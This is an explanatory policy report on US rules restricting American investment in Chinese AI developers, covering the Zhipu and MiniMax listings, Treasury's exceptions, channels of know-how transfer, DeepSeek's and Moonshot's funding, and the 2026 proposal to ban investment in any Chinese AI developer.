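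The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026) gives the sum for Zhipu, and DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO* gives the sum for MiniMax. More than half of each sum came from cornerstone investors, who agree before a listing to buy a set amount of shares. Zhipu had 11, according to Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, and MiniMax had 14, according to Yicai's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*. Zhipu's included Taikang Life Insurance and GF Fund Management, according to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments*. MiniMax's included Alibaba, Aspex and Mirae Asset, according to Yicai, and Eastspring and E Fund, according to Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9*. None of the buyers named in these reports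 is an American firm.

American institutions could still have bought MiniMax's shares. The company made its international offering partly under Rule 144A, according to Davis Polk's *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*. This US securities rule lets a company sell unregistered shares to large institutions in the United States.

Zhipu, at least, could probably have sold every share at the same price without any American buyers. Yicai reported that international investors applied for 15.3 times the shares available to them, and Hong Kong investors for 1,159.5 times theirs. These figures overstate real demand, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them.

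Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on research and development, or roughly $390 million before expenses. At the price DeepSeek assumed for renting chips, that would pay for V3's final training run about 70 times. Six months later Zhipu raised about seven times as much as in its first offering, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it.

### Buying in the offering itself

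When an American buys Zhipu's shares on the exchange, the money goes to the previous owner, whereas in an offering it goes to Zhipu, which can spend it on chips. The Department of the Treasury based its exception on intangible benefits, not on this difference.

For a year, it was unclear how the rule treated initial public offerings. Treasury said in 2024 that a bank buying unlisted shares to resell them, as underwriters do, was making a covered investment, because the bank would provide capital and could also help the company reach a market. *Navigating the U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (Wolber and Bhavsar, 2026) describes how lawyers then disagreed about ordinary investors. Some thought that nobody could rely on the exception until the offering was over, while others thought that Treasury's statement applied only to those who bought in order to resell.

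Treasury answered on 23 December 2025, a week before Zhipu opened its offering. Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026) explains that an investor can qualify for the exception if the shares are trading publicly by the time the investor receives them, even if the contract was signed earlier. Shares received before public trading begins may still fall under the rule, according to Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

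The difference can be as small as an hour. MiniMax's timetable made its share certificates valid at 8 a.m. on 9 January, and trading was due to begin at 9. Wolber and Bhavsar suspect that Treasury did not consider this level of detail. They still advise caution, but report a growing consensus among market participants that cornerstone purchases qualify.

The December answers also exempt new shares identical to those already trading, and bonds that convert only into listed shares. Zhipu sold securities of these kinds in July, and MiniMax did so in the deal described in Davis Polk's *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds*. So an American institution could probably have put new money into either company in 2026 without reporting it.

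American banks may also help a Chinese AI company list, as long as they don't acquire unlisted shares. This fits poorly with the theory behind the rule, since a bank that finds foreign buyers for the shares provides market access whether or not it owns any. The COINS Act would go further and exempt underwriters' temporary purchases, according to Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026).

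Cornerstone investors are a harder case for the theory. Biden's order listed reputation first among the intangible benefits, and a cornerstone investor lends its reputation publicly, because other buyers learn who has committed money before they decide whether to invest. A well-known American institution could give Zhipu some of the standing that Benchmark gave Manus. The rule would ban the institution from buying a private stake in Zhipu but let it buy $100 million of shares on the day of the listing.

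### The other exceptions

The rule makes exceptions for full buyouts, such as Meta's purchase of Manus, and for deals linked to countries that Treasury may approve for having similar controls. The other exceptions are as follows.

| What an American may do | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Buy listed securities, in any country | No rights beyond standard minority protections |
| Buy into an index fund, mutual fund or similar company | The fund is registered or regulated in the United States; same limit on rights |
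| Buy a derivative | It gives no right to acquire shares or assets; same limit on rights |
| Join a foreign fund as a limited partner | A commitment of up to $2 million, or a binding promise about how the fund uses the money; same limit on rights |
| Finance a foreign subsidiary it controls | The money supports work begun before 2 January 2025, or new work outside the listed technologies |
| Pay money already promised to a fund | The promise was binding before 2 January 2025 |
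| Acquire votes when a borrower defaults | The American bank is a passive member of the lending group |
| Accept shares or options as pay | They are compensation for employment |

The exception for index funds is the easiest to defend if the aim is to stop know-how transfer, because a fund that tracks an index buys whatever the index contains and its customers have no contact with the companies. One commenter called the exception the "passive-index loophole". The Department of the Treasury replied that it had deliberately exempted investments unlikely to transfer intangible benefits.

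Passive buying can still help a company raise more money from each new share by pushing up the share price. MiniMax sold 29.2 million shares at HK$165 in January. In its later placement it sold 35.6 million at an average of about HK$268, raising nearly twice as much from about a fifth more shares. There is no evidence on how much index funds contributed to the higher price.

Treasury was much stricter with limited partners. It had proposed two versions of the exception, one for passive investors who supplied no more than half of a fund's assets and another for commitments of up to $1 million. Several commenters preferred the first, and none preferred the second. One commenter randomly sampled 400 limited-partner investments in its own funds and found that 255 exceeded $1 million. Treasury chose the second version anyway but doubled the limit to $2 million. It reasoned that even a passive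 investor could be valuable to a Chinese company, which might use its link with an established American institution to gain legitimacy and further financing.

That reasoning would apply at least as well to a cornerstone investor, who has a direct link with the company, but the exception for listed shares has no dollar limit. It also casts doubt on letting larger limited partners qualify through a promise, because the fund may still make covered deals with other people's money. Treasury argued that an American without money in the company has no reason to help it. That is sensible with regard to advice, but the fund can still mention its American backers to the companies it buys into.

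The exception for old commitments has little to do with know-how. Treasury included it to be fair to investors who had promised money to a fund before knowing what the fund would buy. It is narrow, because it does not cover contracts to buy shares in a particular Chinese company. Officials first proposed to cover only commitments made before Biden signed the order in August 2023, then moved the cut-off to January 2025. This gave investors almost 17 more months to make exempt commitments, during which they could read in detail what the government planned to restrict.

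The exception for dealings within a corporate group matters more for technical know-how. An American company that controls a subsidiary in China can keep financing AI work the subsidiary was already doing when the rule took effect, but can't use it to start new work that the rule covers. Treasury made the exception to avoid disrupting existing businesses. It refused to extend it to Chinese affiliates that the American company does not control, because they might pass the benefits on to the Chinese authorities.

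### The condition on shareholders' rights

Four of the exceptions (listed securities, registered funds, derivatives and limited-partner stakes) apply only if the investor gets no rights in the Chinese company beyond "standard minority shareholder protections". Treasury gave six examples. Five let a small shareholder block something:

- a sale of nearly all the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy;
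- contracts between the company and its majority investors;
- guarantees of the majority investors' debts;
- changes to the rights of the small shareholder's own class of shares;
- changes to the company's founding documents that affect these protections.

The sixth is a right to buy more shares when the company issues new ones, so that the investor's percentage does not shrink.

All six protect an existing investment without letting the shareholder choose a strategy or a manager. Wolber and Bhavsar call this a distinction between "negative" and "positive" rights, and note that Treasury has not explained it much further.

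According to Debevoise, Chinese company law gives even small shareholders in listed companies, in some cases those with 1%, a right to propose directors. In 2024 Treasury treated this as a positive right, so an American who bought enough shares could lose the exception without asking for influence. Treasury reversed its position in the December 2025 answers. A right to nominate a director is now acceptable if similar shareholders generally have it, but a right to appoint one is never acceptable.

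The new position is easier to accept, because a right that comes automatically with the shares is little evidence of an investor's intentions. It does allow slightly more influence, since an American investor with no right to a board seat can still get a director if the other shareholders elect its nominee. This would be difficult at MiniMax, because holders of shares with extra votes control the company.

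### How well the rule separates money from influence

These conditions are the 2025 rule's most direct attempt to allow investment while preventing the transfer of know-how. They work well for someone who buys a few listed shares through a broker, but less well for an investor who has useful contacts and wants the company to succeed, because the conditions cover the investor's formal rights and not their conduct.

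Venture investors often help companies without a formal right to do so. In a survey by Gompers and colleagues, most said they gave strategic guidance. Venture firms get no board seat in more than half of their investments, so some of that guidance probably came from investors without one. A large holder of MiniMax's listed shares could likewise introduce the company to customers, and would have a financial reason to do so.

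The rule, by contrast, covers too much when the company is private. Commenters asked Treasury to exempt small stakes, such as those below 5%, or those within limits of both $10 million and 5%. Treasury refused, because young companies may want an investor's endorsement or contacts as much as its money. That is a good reason to cover accelerators, but a weaker one to cover an investor who owns 1%, has no special rights and never speaks to the founders.

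So whether the rule restricts an investment depends mostly on whether the shares trade on a stock exchange, with the condition on rights as a second test. Amidi paid a fine over an unreported private stake of about $92,000, while an institution could have bought a far larger stake in Zhipu on the exchange without filing a form. That difference is reasonable only if the rule is meant to stop the transfer of managerial know-how, not to limit the flow of money.

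### Channels that were never investments

The rule's exceptions exempt deals it would otherwise cover, but much technical know-how moves in ways the rule never covered, because nobody buys a share or anything like one.

**American laboratories in China.** Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 and later renamed it Microsoft Research Asia. In 2015 four of its researchers, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, published residual networks, a design that makes models with many layers much easier to train by letting information skip some of the layers. Large language models still use the idea. Sun left in 2016 to become chief scientist of Megvii, the facial recognition company that GGV also backed. He brought years of experience in training such systems, and the House committee's account of GGV's stake describes no comparable contribution.

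Know-how moved in both directions. Kaiming He went to Facebook in the same year, and Microsoft could use whatever its laboratory discovered. Researchers in Beijing did the work themselves, so residual networks were not American knowledge that leaked to China. The laboratory gave them money, colleagues and experience.

The 2025 rule covers an American company that sets up a new operation in China to develop a listed kind of AI. But if a Chinese subsidiary was already doing such work, its American parent can keep funding it under the exception for corporate groups.

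**Hiring.** Americans may work for any Chinese AI company, including one in which they may not invest, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The main restriction is that an American with a say in a foreign company's investment decisions may not approve a deal that would be illegal for Americans. Most engineers never make such decisions. The rule also doesn't affect Chinese engineers who return home after working at an American company. The clearest example in AI is Moonshot's founding team, some of whom had worked on Google's models.

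In the same answers, Treasury says that technology licences and consulting contracts are outside the rule unless somebody uses them to evade it. Treasury also did not mean to cover joint research between universities. Export controls apply to these exchanges only where the information concerns controlled items. A consultant who has managed large training runs could in principle teach a Chinese developer a great deal, though there is little public evidence of this happening in AI.

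**Papers and open models.** "Attention Is All You Need," a 2017 paper from Google, introduced the transformer, the design that almost every large language model now uses, including DeepSeek's. No known investment in a Chinese AI company has transferred anything of comparable technical value. Papers often leave out practical details, such as which settings did not work and how the team recovered from a failed training run. But when a model's weights are published, engineers can run it, test it and train it further without knowing exactly how it was made.

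Treasury counts the computation used to train both models when a developer transfers knowledge from one to the other, according to its published answers. This settles how to count training compute for distilled models, which the regulations alone left open. It also supports counting the original training of the models that Manus fine-tuned. A Chinese start-up that distils a very large published model may therefore become off limits to American investors, but the rule does not stop it from learning from the model.

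### Which channels carry the most technical know-how

| Rank | Channel | What it can carry | Under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiring people who have trained large models | Written and unwritten skills, applied directly to the company's own problems | Not covered |
| 2 | American laboratories in China | Years of shared practice, which reaches Chinese companies mainly when staff leave | New ones covered, existing work largely exempt |
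| 3 | Published papers | Methods and results, available to everyone | Not covered |
| 4 | Open models | A finished system to study and adapt | Not covered, though their compute may count |
| 5 | Licences and consulting | Possibly a lot, but with few known cases | Not covered unless used for evasion |
| 6 | Private venture stakes | Mostly introductions to people with the skills | Banned or reportable |
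| 7 | Listed shares | Almost nothing | Exempt |

This ranking is a judgement based on individual cases, since nobody has measured these flows on a common scale. Hiring ranks above papers because a company that has read the papers may still fail at a large training run, and an experienced engineer can often say why. Laboratories come just below hiring because much of what their staff learn stays inside the American company until somebody leaves. One could also put papers first, since they reach thousands of engineers at once.

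Consulting's place in the table is the least certain. Private contracts would leave few traces, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that consulting is rare. The ranking of private venture stakes is more certain, because the House committee gave no example of an investor teaching a Chinese developer how to train a model. If the table ranked routes by managerial know-how instead, private stakes would be near the top.

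### Whether to widen the rule or control something else

Some people think the rule has too many loopholes. In 2024 one commenter supported denying dangerous Chinese companies access to all American investors and capital markets, and another asked Treasury to drop the exception for limited partners. Zhipu's listing is a good example for them, because the Commerce Department restricts sales of American technology to the company over its alleged military work, while Treasury lets American institutions help pay for its research.

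A ban on buying such shares would target money, however, and Zhipu had many other willing buyers. It would also require ordinary funds to find out which AI models every Chinese technology company in their portfolios was training. The American fund industry's trade body, ICI (2025), told Treasury that the exception was a "key element" of a workable program. ICI has an interest in saying this because its members would bear the cost of a ban, but the burden on funds would be real.

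The US government has restricted the sixth channel in the table and left most of the first five alone. If its concern is technical know-how, one could conclude that investment was the wrong thing to control. But controls on the first five would do the United States far more harm. A ban on working for Chinese AI companies would limit where Americans can take jobs. Restrictions on publishing would also slow American researchers, who build on one another's papers and on Chinese ones. Blocking a venture deal does little harm by comparison, so it can be worthwhile even though investment is a minor channel.

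The second conclusion fits the evidence on technical know-how better, and extending the rule to listed shares would not change that. The rule is reasonably well targeted at managerial know-how and reputation, since private stakes are a main route for both, but its treatment of cornerstone investors is hard to justify.

Officials who wanted the rule to cover technical know-how could start by narrowing the exception for corporate groups, the only large one that protects places where American companies' engineers and Chinese engineers may work together every day. But this could backfire, because if an American company had to close a laboratory in Beijing, Chinese AI developers would be eager to hire its researchers.

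## How Chinese AI developers have been funded since the restrictions

Most American money had left Chinese start-ups before President Biden signed the executive order in August 2023. Since then the leading Chinese AI developers have raised far more from Chinese technology groups, state funds and, in DeepSeek's case, the founder himself. Because the money left first, it is hard to tell how much the restrictions changed.

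### American money before and after August 2023

No public dataset appears to give annual figures for American investment in Chinese AI up to 2026. Some data firms count American investment in Chinese start-ups of every kind. PitchBook has also counted foreign investment in Chinese AI, but without separating American investors from other foreign ones.

The first table lists the all-sector counts. Rhodium Group's figures come from The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money* (2023), and PitchBook's come from InvestmentNews' *US venture capitalists gain greater access to China*. S&P Global (2024) made its own count. The last row uses Dealroom data from China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025). By that count, Americans provided over 20% of Chinese start-up funding in 2017 and 2018, but under 2% of the $6.9 billion raised in early 2025.

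| Period | American investment in Chinese start-ups, all sectors | Data firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $14.4 billion | Rhodium Group |
| 2022 | $1.3 billion | Rhodium Group |
| April–June 2022 | $2.4 billion | PitchBook |
| April–June 2023 | $0.2 billion | PitchBook |
| January–March 2024 | $0.28 billion, in 21 rounds | S&P Global |
| January–March 2025 | Under $0.14 billion | Dealroom |

These rows do not form one series. PitchBook's total for three months of 2022 is higher than Rhodium's for the whole year, probably because PitchBook counts everything raised in a round with an American participant and Rhodium counts only the Americans' part. But the fall within each count is too large for definitions to explain, and most of it came before the order. Only the last row dates from after the rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

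The number of deals fell much less than the money did. In a broader count of private equity, S&P Global (2024) found that American firms invested $650 million in China in the first half of 2024, 88.9% less than a year earlier. They made 45 deals, down 23.7%. So the deals that disappeared were mainly big ones, and small deals can bring just as much advice.

The best yearly figures for AI alone are in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a PitchBook note. The note gives the foreign share for only some years, and that share includes all the money in any round that a foreign investor joined.

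| Year | Venture money raised by Chinese AI companies | Deals | Share raised in rounds with a foreign investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | 1,408 | About 9–10% at the 2018–2021 peak |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | 1,170 | Not given |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 1,019 | 3.7% |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | 917 | Not given |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 1,013 | 7.1% |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 286 | 21.6% |

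Rounds with a foreign investor raised about $290 million in 2023 and about $750 million in 2025, so foreign participation recovered somewhat even as the American rule took effect. Some of these investors may have been Americans making lawful deals, but they could equally have come from the Gulf, Singapore or Japan. The jump in early 2026 is weak evidence of a trend because foreigners joined only about eight deals (2.9%), and with so few, one or two large rounds can change the share greatly.

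PitchBook's shares are also hard to reconcile with CSET's finding that rounds with American investors raised 37% of the money in Chinese AI between 2015 and 2021. PitchBook may treat a firm like Sequoia China as domestic because its partners worked in China, while CSET may have counted it as American. The trend within each dataset is therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

### How Sequoia and GGV left China

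In June 2023, two months before the order, Sequoia announced that its Chinese business would become a separate firm. It said that companies backed by its different branches were coming into conflict and that the shared name caused confusion. The branches agreed to stop sharing profits and office functions by the end of that year. Neil Shen still ran the Chinese firm, which took the English name HongShan, or HSG. The firm had always used that name, Chinese for "redwood", in China, so Chinese founders would hardly have noticed a change.

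GGV announced a similar split that September, after the order and the start of the House inquiry. Its American partners formed Notable Capital, and its Asian business became Granite Asia, based in Singapore.

Some ties outlasted these separations. American limited partners did not get back the money they had already committed to older funds when the management firms split, and the 2025 rule exempts binding commitments of that kind. Chinese and American firms could also still invest in the same companies. In 2023, HongShan and the American firm General Atlantic both took part in a $2 billion round for the clothing company Shein. S&P Global lists it as the year's only billion-dollar round in China with an American venture investor. It is not publicly known how often former colleagues still exchange advice or introductions.

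When Sequoia China separated from Sequoia and became HongShan, the people who had learned venture investing there kept their skills, their Chinese contacts and in effect their name. The American rule does not restrict HongShan's own investments unless a US person controls it, and HongShan has since invested in Manus without having to notify Treasury. Its companies probably lost easy access to Sequoia's partners in California.

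### Other reasons for the fall

Chinese policy drove some investors away. In late 2020, regulators in Beijing stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, and over the next two years they fined or restricted several other large technology firms. InvestmentNews noted that the crackdown had limited investors' potential gains from Chinese start-ups.

Venture funds also need a way to sell their stakes. In Tng and George's data, the value of listings and sales of Chinese AI companies fell from $75.1 billion in 2021 to $8.3 billion in 2023, although the listing of the video app Kuaishou probably made up most of the 2021 figure. The median time from founding or first funding to a sale or listing rose from five or six years in the late 2010s to nearly ten in 2025, about the life of a typical fund. New York, once the obvious place for such companies to list, had become a difficult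 market by October 2024, when WeRide, a developer of self-driving cars, raised only $120 million on Nasdaq at a valuation of about $4.3 billion.

American export controls made some AI companies riskier to back, because a developer that cannot buy the best chips may fall behind. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the October 2022 controls as the decisive shift towards restricting the computing power behind advanced AI. By 2024 China's weak economy was also deterring investors, Gavin Geminder of the accounting firm KPMG told S&P Global. Investors were losing interest in the country generally, and funds focused on mainland China raised $350 million in the first half of 2025, compared with $24.88 billion in all of 2024, according to S&P Global (2025).

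Part of the fall reflected a worldwide decline. Between the second quarters of 2022 and 2023, the value of rounds with American investors fell by 51% worldwide and by 92% in China, where it dropped from $2.4 billion to $0.2 billion. If the Chinese figure had fallen at the worldwide rate, it would have been about $1.2 billion. The remaining difference of roughly $1 billion a quarter was due to causes specific to China, and it arose before the order was issued.

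Expectation of the order may have been one of these causes. In Foreign Investment Watch's *Many VCs may be underestimating the full impact of outbound rule* (2023), the lawyer Ulrika Swanson said firms had known restrictions were coming and had begun to distance themselves from China. Only 16% of respondents to the publication's survey expected a significant effect on their business, though most had not yet read the proposal. If Swanson is right, comparing investment before and after August 2023 misses the part of the effect that came before the order.

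### No study isolates the effect

No published study appears to have separated the effect of the order or the 2025 rule from these other causes. A researcher could compare American investment in Chinese AI with American investment in Chinese sectors the rule does not cover, before and after the rule took effect, and use European and Asian investors as a second comparison. But so few American deals remained by 2023 that even a large effect would be hard to detect, and measuring know-how as well would be harder still.

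The closest causal evidence on funding comes from the trade war that began in 2018. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare Chinese industries that were more and less exposed to it. Independent venture funds invested less in the exposed industries, partly because successful exits had become less likely, while government venture funds did not cut their rate of investment. This suggests that Chinese state funding can hold steady when American policy discourages private investors, although the shock was a trade war, not a ban on investing.

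*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) applied a similar design to patents to study knowledge flows. In fields targeted by American technology restrictions, American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to other fields. Applications there by Chinese organisations and other foreigners did not fall significantly. The study covers technology restrictions as a group, so it does not isolate the effect of the investment rule. Patent applications are also an imperfect measure of knowledge flows, because an American company may stop filing in China if it no longer expects to sell there.

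Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025) reviewed research on foreign investment in American start-ups, the opposite of the flow that outbound rules restrict. They concluded that such investment transfers measurable knowledge across borders, and that restricting it harms domestic start-ups and venture firms. This supports the general idea that knowledge moves with investment, but doesn't show that American investors transferred it to China or that a ban would have prevented the transfer.

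### DeepSeek's money

DeepSeek had no American investors to lose. High-Flyer, a hedge fund also started by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, provided all of its funding until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Liang had refused outside money for years. Tng and George list a $700 million round in August 2025, but several later reports, one based on a regulatory filing, describe the June 2026 round as the company's first from outside investors.

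That round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and valued DeepSeek at more than 350 billion yuan ($52 billion), according to the filing reported in Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) breaks down most of the sum: Liang himself invested 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital 3 billion each. The state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested 1 billion.

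Fortune (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek had taken its first outside money, from the Chinese government. In the completed round, a state fund supplied only about 2% of the money but got better terms than any other investor. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, while the other investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up.

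By late November 2026 DeepSeek had raised a much larger second round, which The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* put at nearly $16 billion. DeepSeek has not published the amount, but it can be checked against registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The investors' joint vehicle holds 17.3% of a company worth about 615.5 billion yuan, so its stake is worth roughly 106 billion yuan, close to the reported 105.5 billion. Tencent and CATL were again the largest contributors, followed by the state-owned operator China Mobile and a Citic Securities subsidiary. Phone makers, a car maker and China Telecom also joined.

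The two rounds brought in about $23 billion, more than twice what PitchBook counted for all Chinese AI start-ups in 2025. None of the named investors is American. An American fund probably could not have joined lawfully, because DeepSeek's V4-Pro model has probably crossed the compute threshold above which US investment is banned.

Some investors could evidently offer more than money. China Mobile and the phone makers could put DeepSeek's models in front of hundreds of millions of people, which is the kind of market access that Biden's order cited as a risk of American investment. They can help less with reaching customers in Europe or the United States. By contrast, a subsidiary of Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, bought into the first round through a private equity fund and presumably had little knowledge of AI to share.

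DeepSeek can also use the money to hire people with know-how. Its plans for the first funding round include hiring, computing power and model development, according to TMTPost. The American rule does not restrict whom DeepSeek may hire.

### Moonshot and the other replacement investors

Moonshot started with American-linked money, including about $30 million from Sequoia China in 2023. In February 2024, six months after the order, it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $2.5 billion. That round was more than 30 times as large as Sequoia China's investment, and most of the money came from Alibaba. Tencent joined a later round that year. Moonshot raised another $700 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $10 billion, according to Tng and George.

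Alibaba trains its own large models and rents out computing power, so it has engineers who know how to keep a big training run going. Most American venture firms have no such engineers. If any investor has taught Moonshot's staff about training models, it was more likely Alibaba than Sequoia China. There is no public record that Alibaba did so, and it has a reason not to share what it knows, since the two companies compete.

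State investors have grown more important across the industry. Tng and George found that they took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025. KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns* links this growth to the retreat of foreign capital and cites Zhipu, also called Z.ai, as an example of a "national policy" company. Gulf investors have played a smaller visible role. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, invested in Zhipu in 2024.

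American policy explains only some of the rise in state money. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* traces part of it to a reform of China's budget law, which made it harder for local governments to give subsidies and encouraged them to buy shares in companies instead. The study compared cities that had relied on subsidies to different degrees before the reform. It also found that private venture investment rose as a result of the reform, so state funds did not simply replace private ones. But the state funds preferred more mature companies, which leaves the youngest start-ups with less help.

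### What the capability gap can show

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis, that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, was about six months behind.

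Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI found on its own index that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The second figure may be more accurate for that period, because developers can train for a public test, knowingly or not. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released.

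Nobody knows how large the gap would be if American firms had kept investing, so the fact that Chinese developers came so close to the frontier without them doesn't show that the restriction failed. If losing American investors' contacts set Moonshot back by one month, the gap would have been two months instead of three without the restriction. Measurements of the gap disagree by several months, so they couldn't reveal that difference. The rule has also been in force for less than two years, and Moonshot had its first backing before that.

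Chinese developers used a great deal of American know-how, but they got it mainly through papers and hiring, which the rule does not restrict. A small gap therefore does not show that they had no need of it. Managerial know-how might not affect test scores at all, since a developer with poor advice on foreign markets could still build an excellent model and sell it badly.

KrASIA cites DeepSeek as an example of American restrictions spurring Chinese innovation. If the restrictions did have that effect, the chip controls were mostly responsible. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, so it had good reason to use its computing power efficiently. A ban on American investors could hardly have had the same effect, because DeepSeek did not want investors.

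### The case for and against

Awan, a former official at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, argued in Semafor's *Reining in outbound investment is long overdue* that American investments bring "a significant transfer of knowledge". FDD Action's *Coalition Letter in Support of Outbound Investment Restrictions to China* (2025) told congressional leaders that American investors had "helped build and sustain" Chinese capabilities in AI and chips. The political scientist Bauerle Danzman (2024) wrote in *Statement for the Record* that the United States was the main overseas investor in China, mostly through venture capital. This supports the case for restrictions, because if foreign investors brought expertise, much of it would have been American. But Bauerle Danzman also told the commission that these flows had already dropped substantially.

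Weinstein and Luong doubted in their CSET study that screening American investment would have a "long-term crippling effect" on Chinese AI, because there were many other sources of capital, according to Winston & Strawn's *Congress ramps up investigations of US venture capital firms* (2023). Bill Gurley, a longtime partner at Benchmark, was impressed by the robotics and AI entrepreneurs he saw on a visit to China and told KrASIA that "innovation doesn't stop" there. Gurley is not a neutral observer, since his old firm had backed Manus, but the funding record since 2023 largely supports his view for established companies.

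Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, a steeper drop than in the market as a whole. Young companies are also the ones an experienced investor can help most. If the restrictions have slowed anyone, it is probably founders who never found a first backer, and they do not appear in a ranking of the best models. The restrictions can be only part of the reason, because total investment in Chinese AI had already fallen by two-thirds between 2021 and 2023.

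## The 2026 proposal to ban investment in any Chinese AI developer

On 22 October 2026, Treasury proposed banning Americans from investing in any Chinese company that develops AI, regardless of the size or purpose of its models. Under the 2025 rule, Americans can invest in many of these companies after filing a notice, or without filing anything. The proposal would remove both options for private stakes but keep most of the current exceptions, including the one for listed shares.

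### What Congress decided and what it left to Treasury

The proposal carries out the COINS Act, which Congress attached to the annual defence law in December 2025. Until then the program rested on Biden's executive order, which a later president could have revoked. The law firm Steptoe says the Act was meant in large part to give the program its own basis in statute. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, sees the Act as a sign that both parties now treat outbound screening as permanent, although its provisions expire after seven years.

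Congress named five sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing, and hypersonic systems. Treasury sets the technical parameters that determine which activities in a sector trigger an investment ban and which only require a notice, according to its press release, reproduced in Newsroom America's *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Congress put AI in the program, but Treasury chose to propose banning investment in every Chinese AI developer. Treasury can also add technologies after consulting congressional committees and the public, and it has proposed adding much of biotechnology, from drugs and vaccines to gene sequencing and brain-computer interfaces.

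The proposal would expand the list of countries from China alone to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, adds that Venezuela is covered only under Nicolás Maduro and does not meet the draft's definition today. The additions matter little for AI, because few American funds were looking for AI start-ups in Cuba or North Korea.

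Congress largely kept the existing exceptions, the penalties and the president's power to waive the rules in the national interest, according to Skadden. Treasury could still fine an investor up to the maximum under the emergency powers law and force it to sell the investment. Congress also told Treasury to set up a procedure for issuing advisory opinions on how it interprets the regulations. Skadden expects these opinions to be narrow.

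Congress authorised up to $150 million to run the program, but at the beginning of 2026 Treasury's budget request for it was under $10 million, with authority to hire seven people. That would still be a big increase on the three officials who handled inquiries in May 2025.

Treasury has 450 days from the signing of the Act to issue its rules, which gives the deadline of 13 March 2027.

### How the treatment of AI would change

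The table compares the 2025 rule with the proposal for a private investment in a Chinese AI company.

| | 2025 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a model trained on more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| Company with a model trained on 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations | Notice, unless another test bans the deal | Ban |
| Company making AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban or notice | Ban |
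| Company making AI for cybersecurity or the control of robots | Notice | Ban |
| Company making any other AI | No restriction | Ban |
| Smallest deal covered | No minimum | No minimum for AI |
| Ties that make a company Chinese | Organised or based in China, or at least half Chinese-owned | Also Chinese "control or direction", or main business activities in China |
| American executive at a foreign firm | Must not direct a banned deal | Same, and must report any notifiable deal they direct |

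WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) describes the new treatment of AI as "significantly more restrictive". Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) calls the changes to the list of technologies and countries "modest", though it counts the AI restrictions among the most significant. Both descriptions can be fair. The proposal would keep the framework of bans, notices and exceptions, but an American fund could no longer lawfully buy a private stake directly in a young Chinese AI company.

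The draft replaces "AI system" with "super intelligence system", or "SI system". Treasury took the name from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order initially gives the term the same meaning as the existing legal definition of AI (Garcia, 2026, *You Can Call it SI. It’s still AI*), so the new name does not limit the ban to superhuman machines.

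The definition is nonetheless very wide. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, summarises it as "anything that runs on a model", including agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Treasury did not define "control of robotic systems" in the 2025 rule, so an investor could argue about which machines the phrase covered. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer help, because a robot that runs on a model would itself be an SI system.

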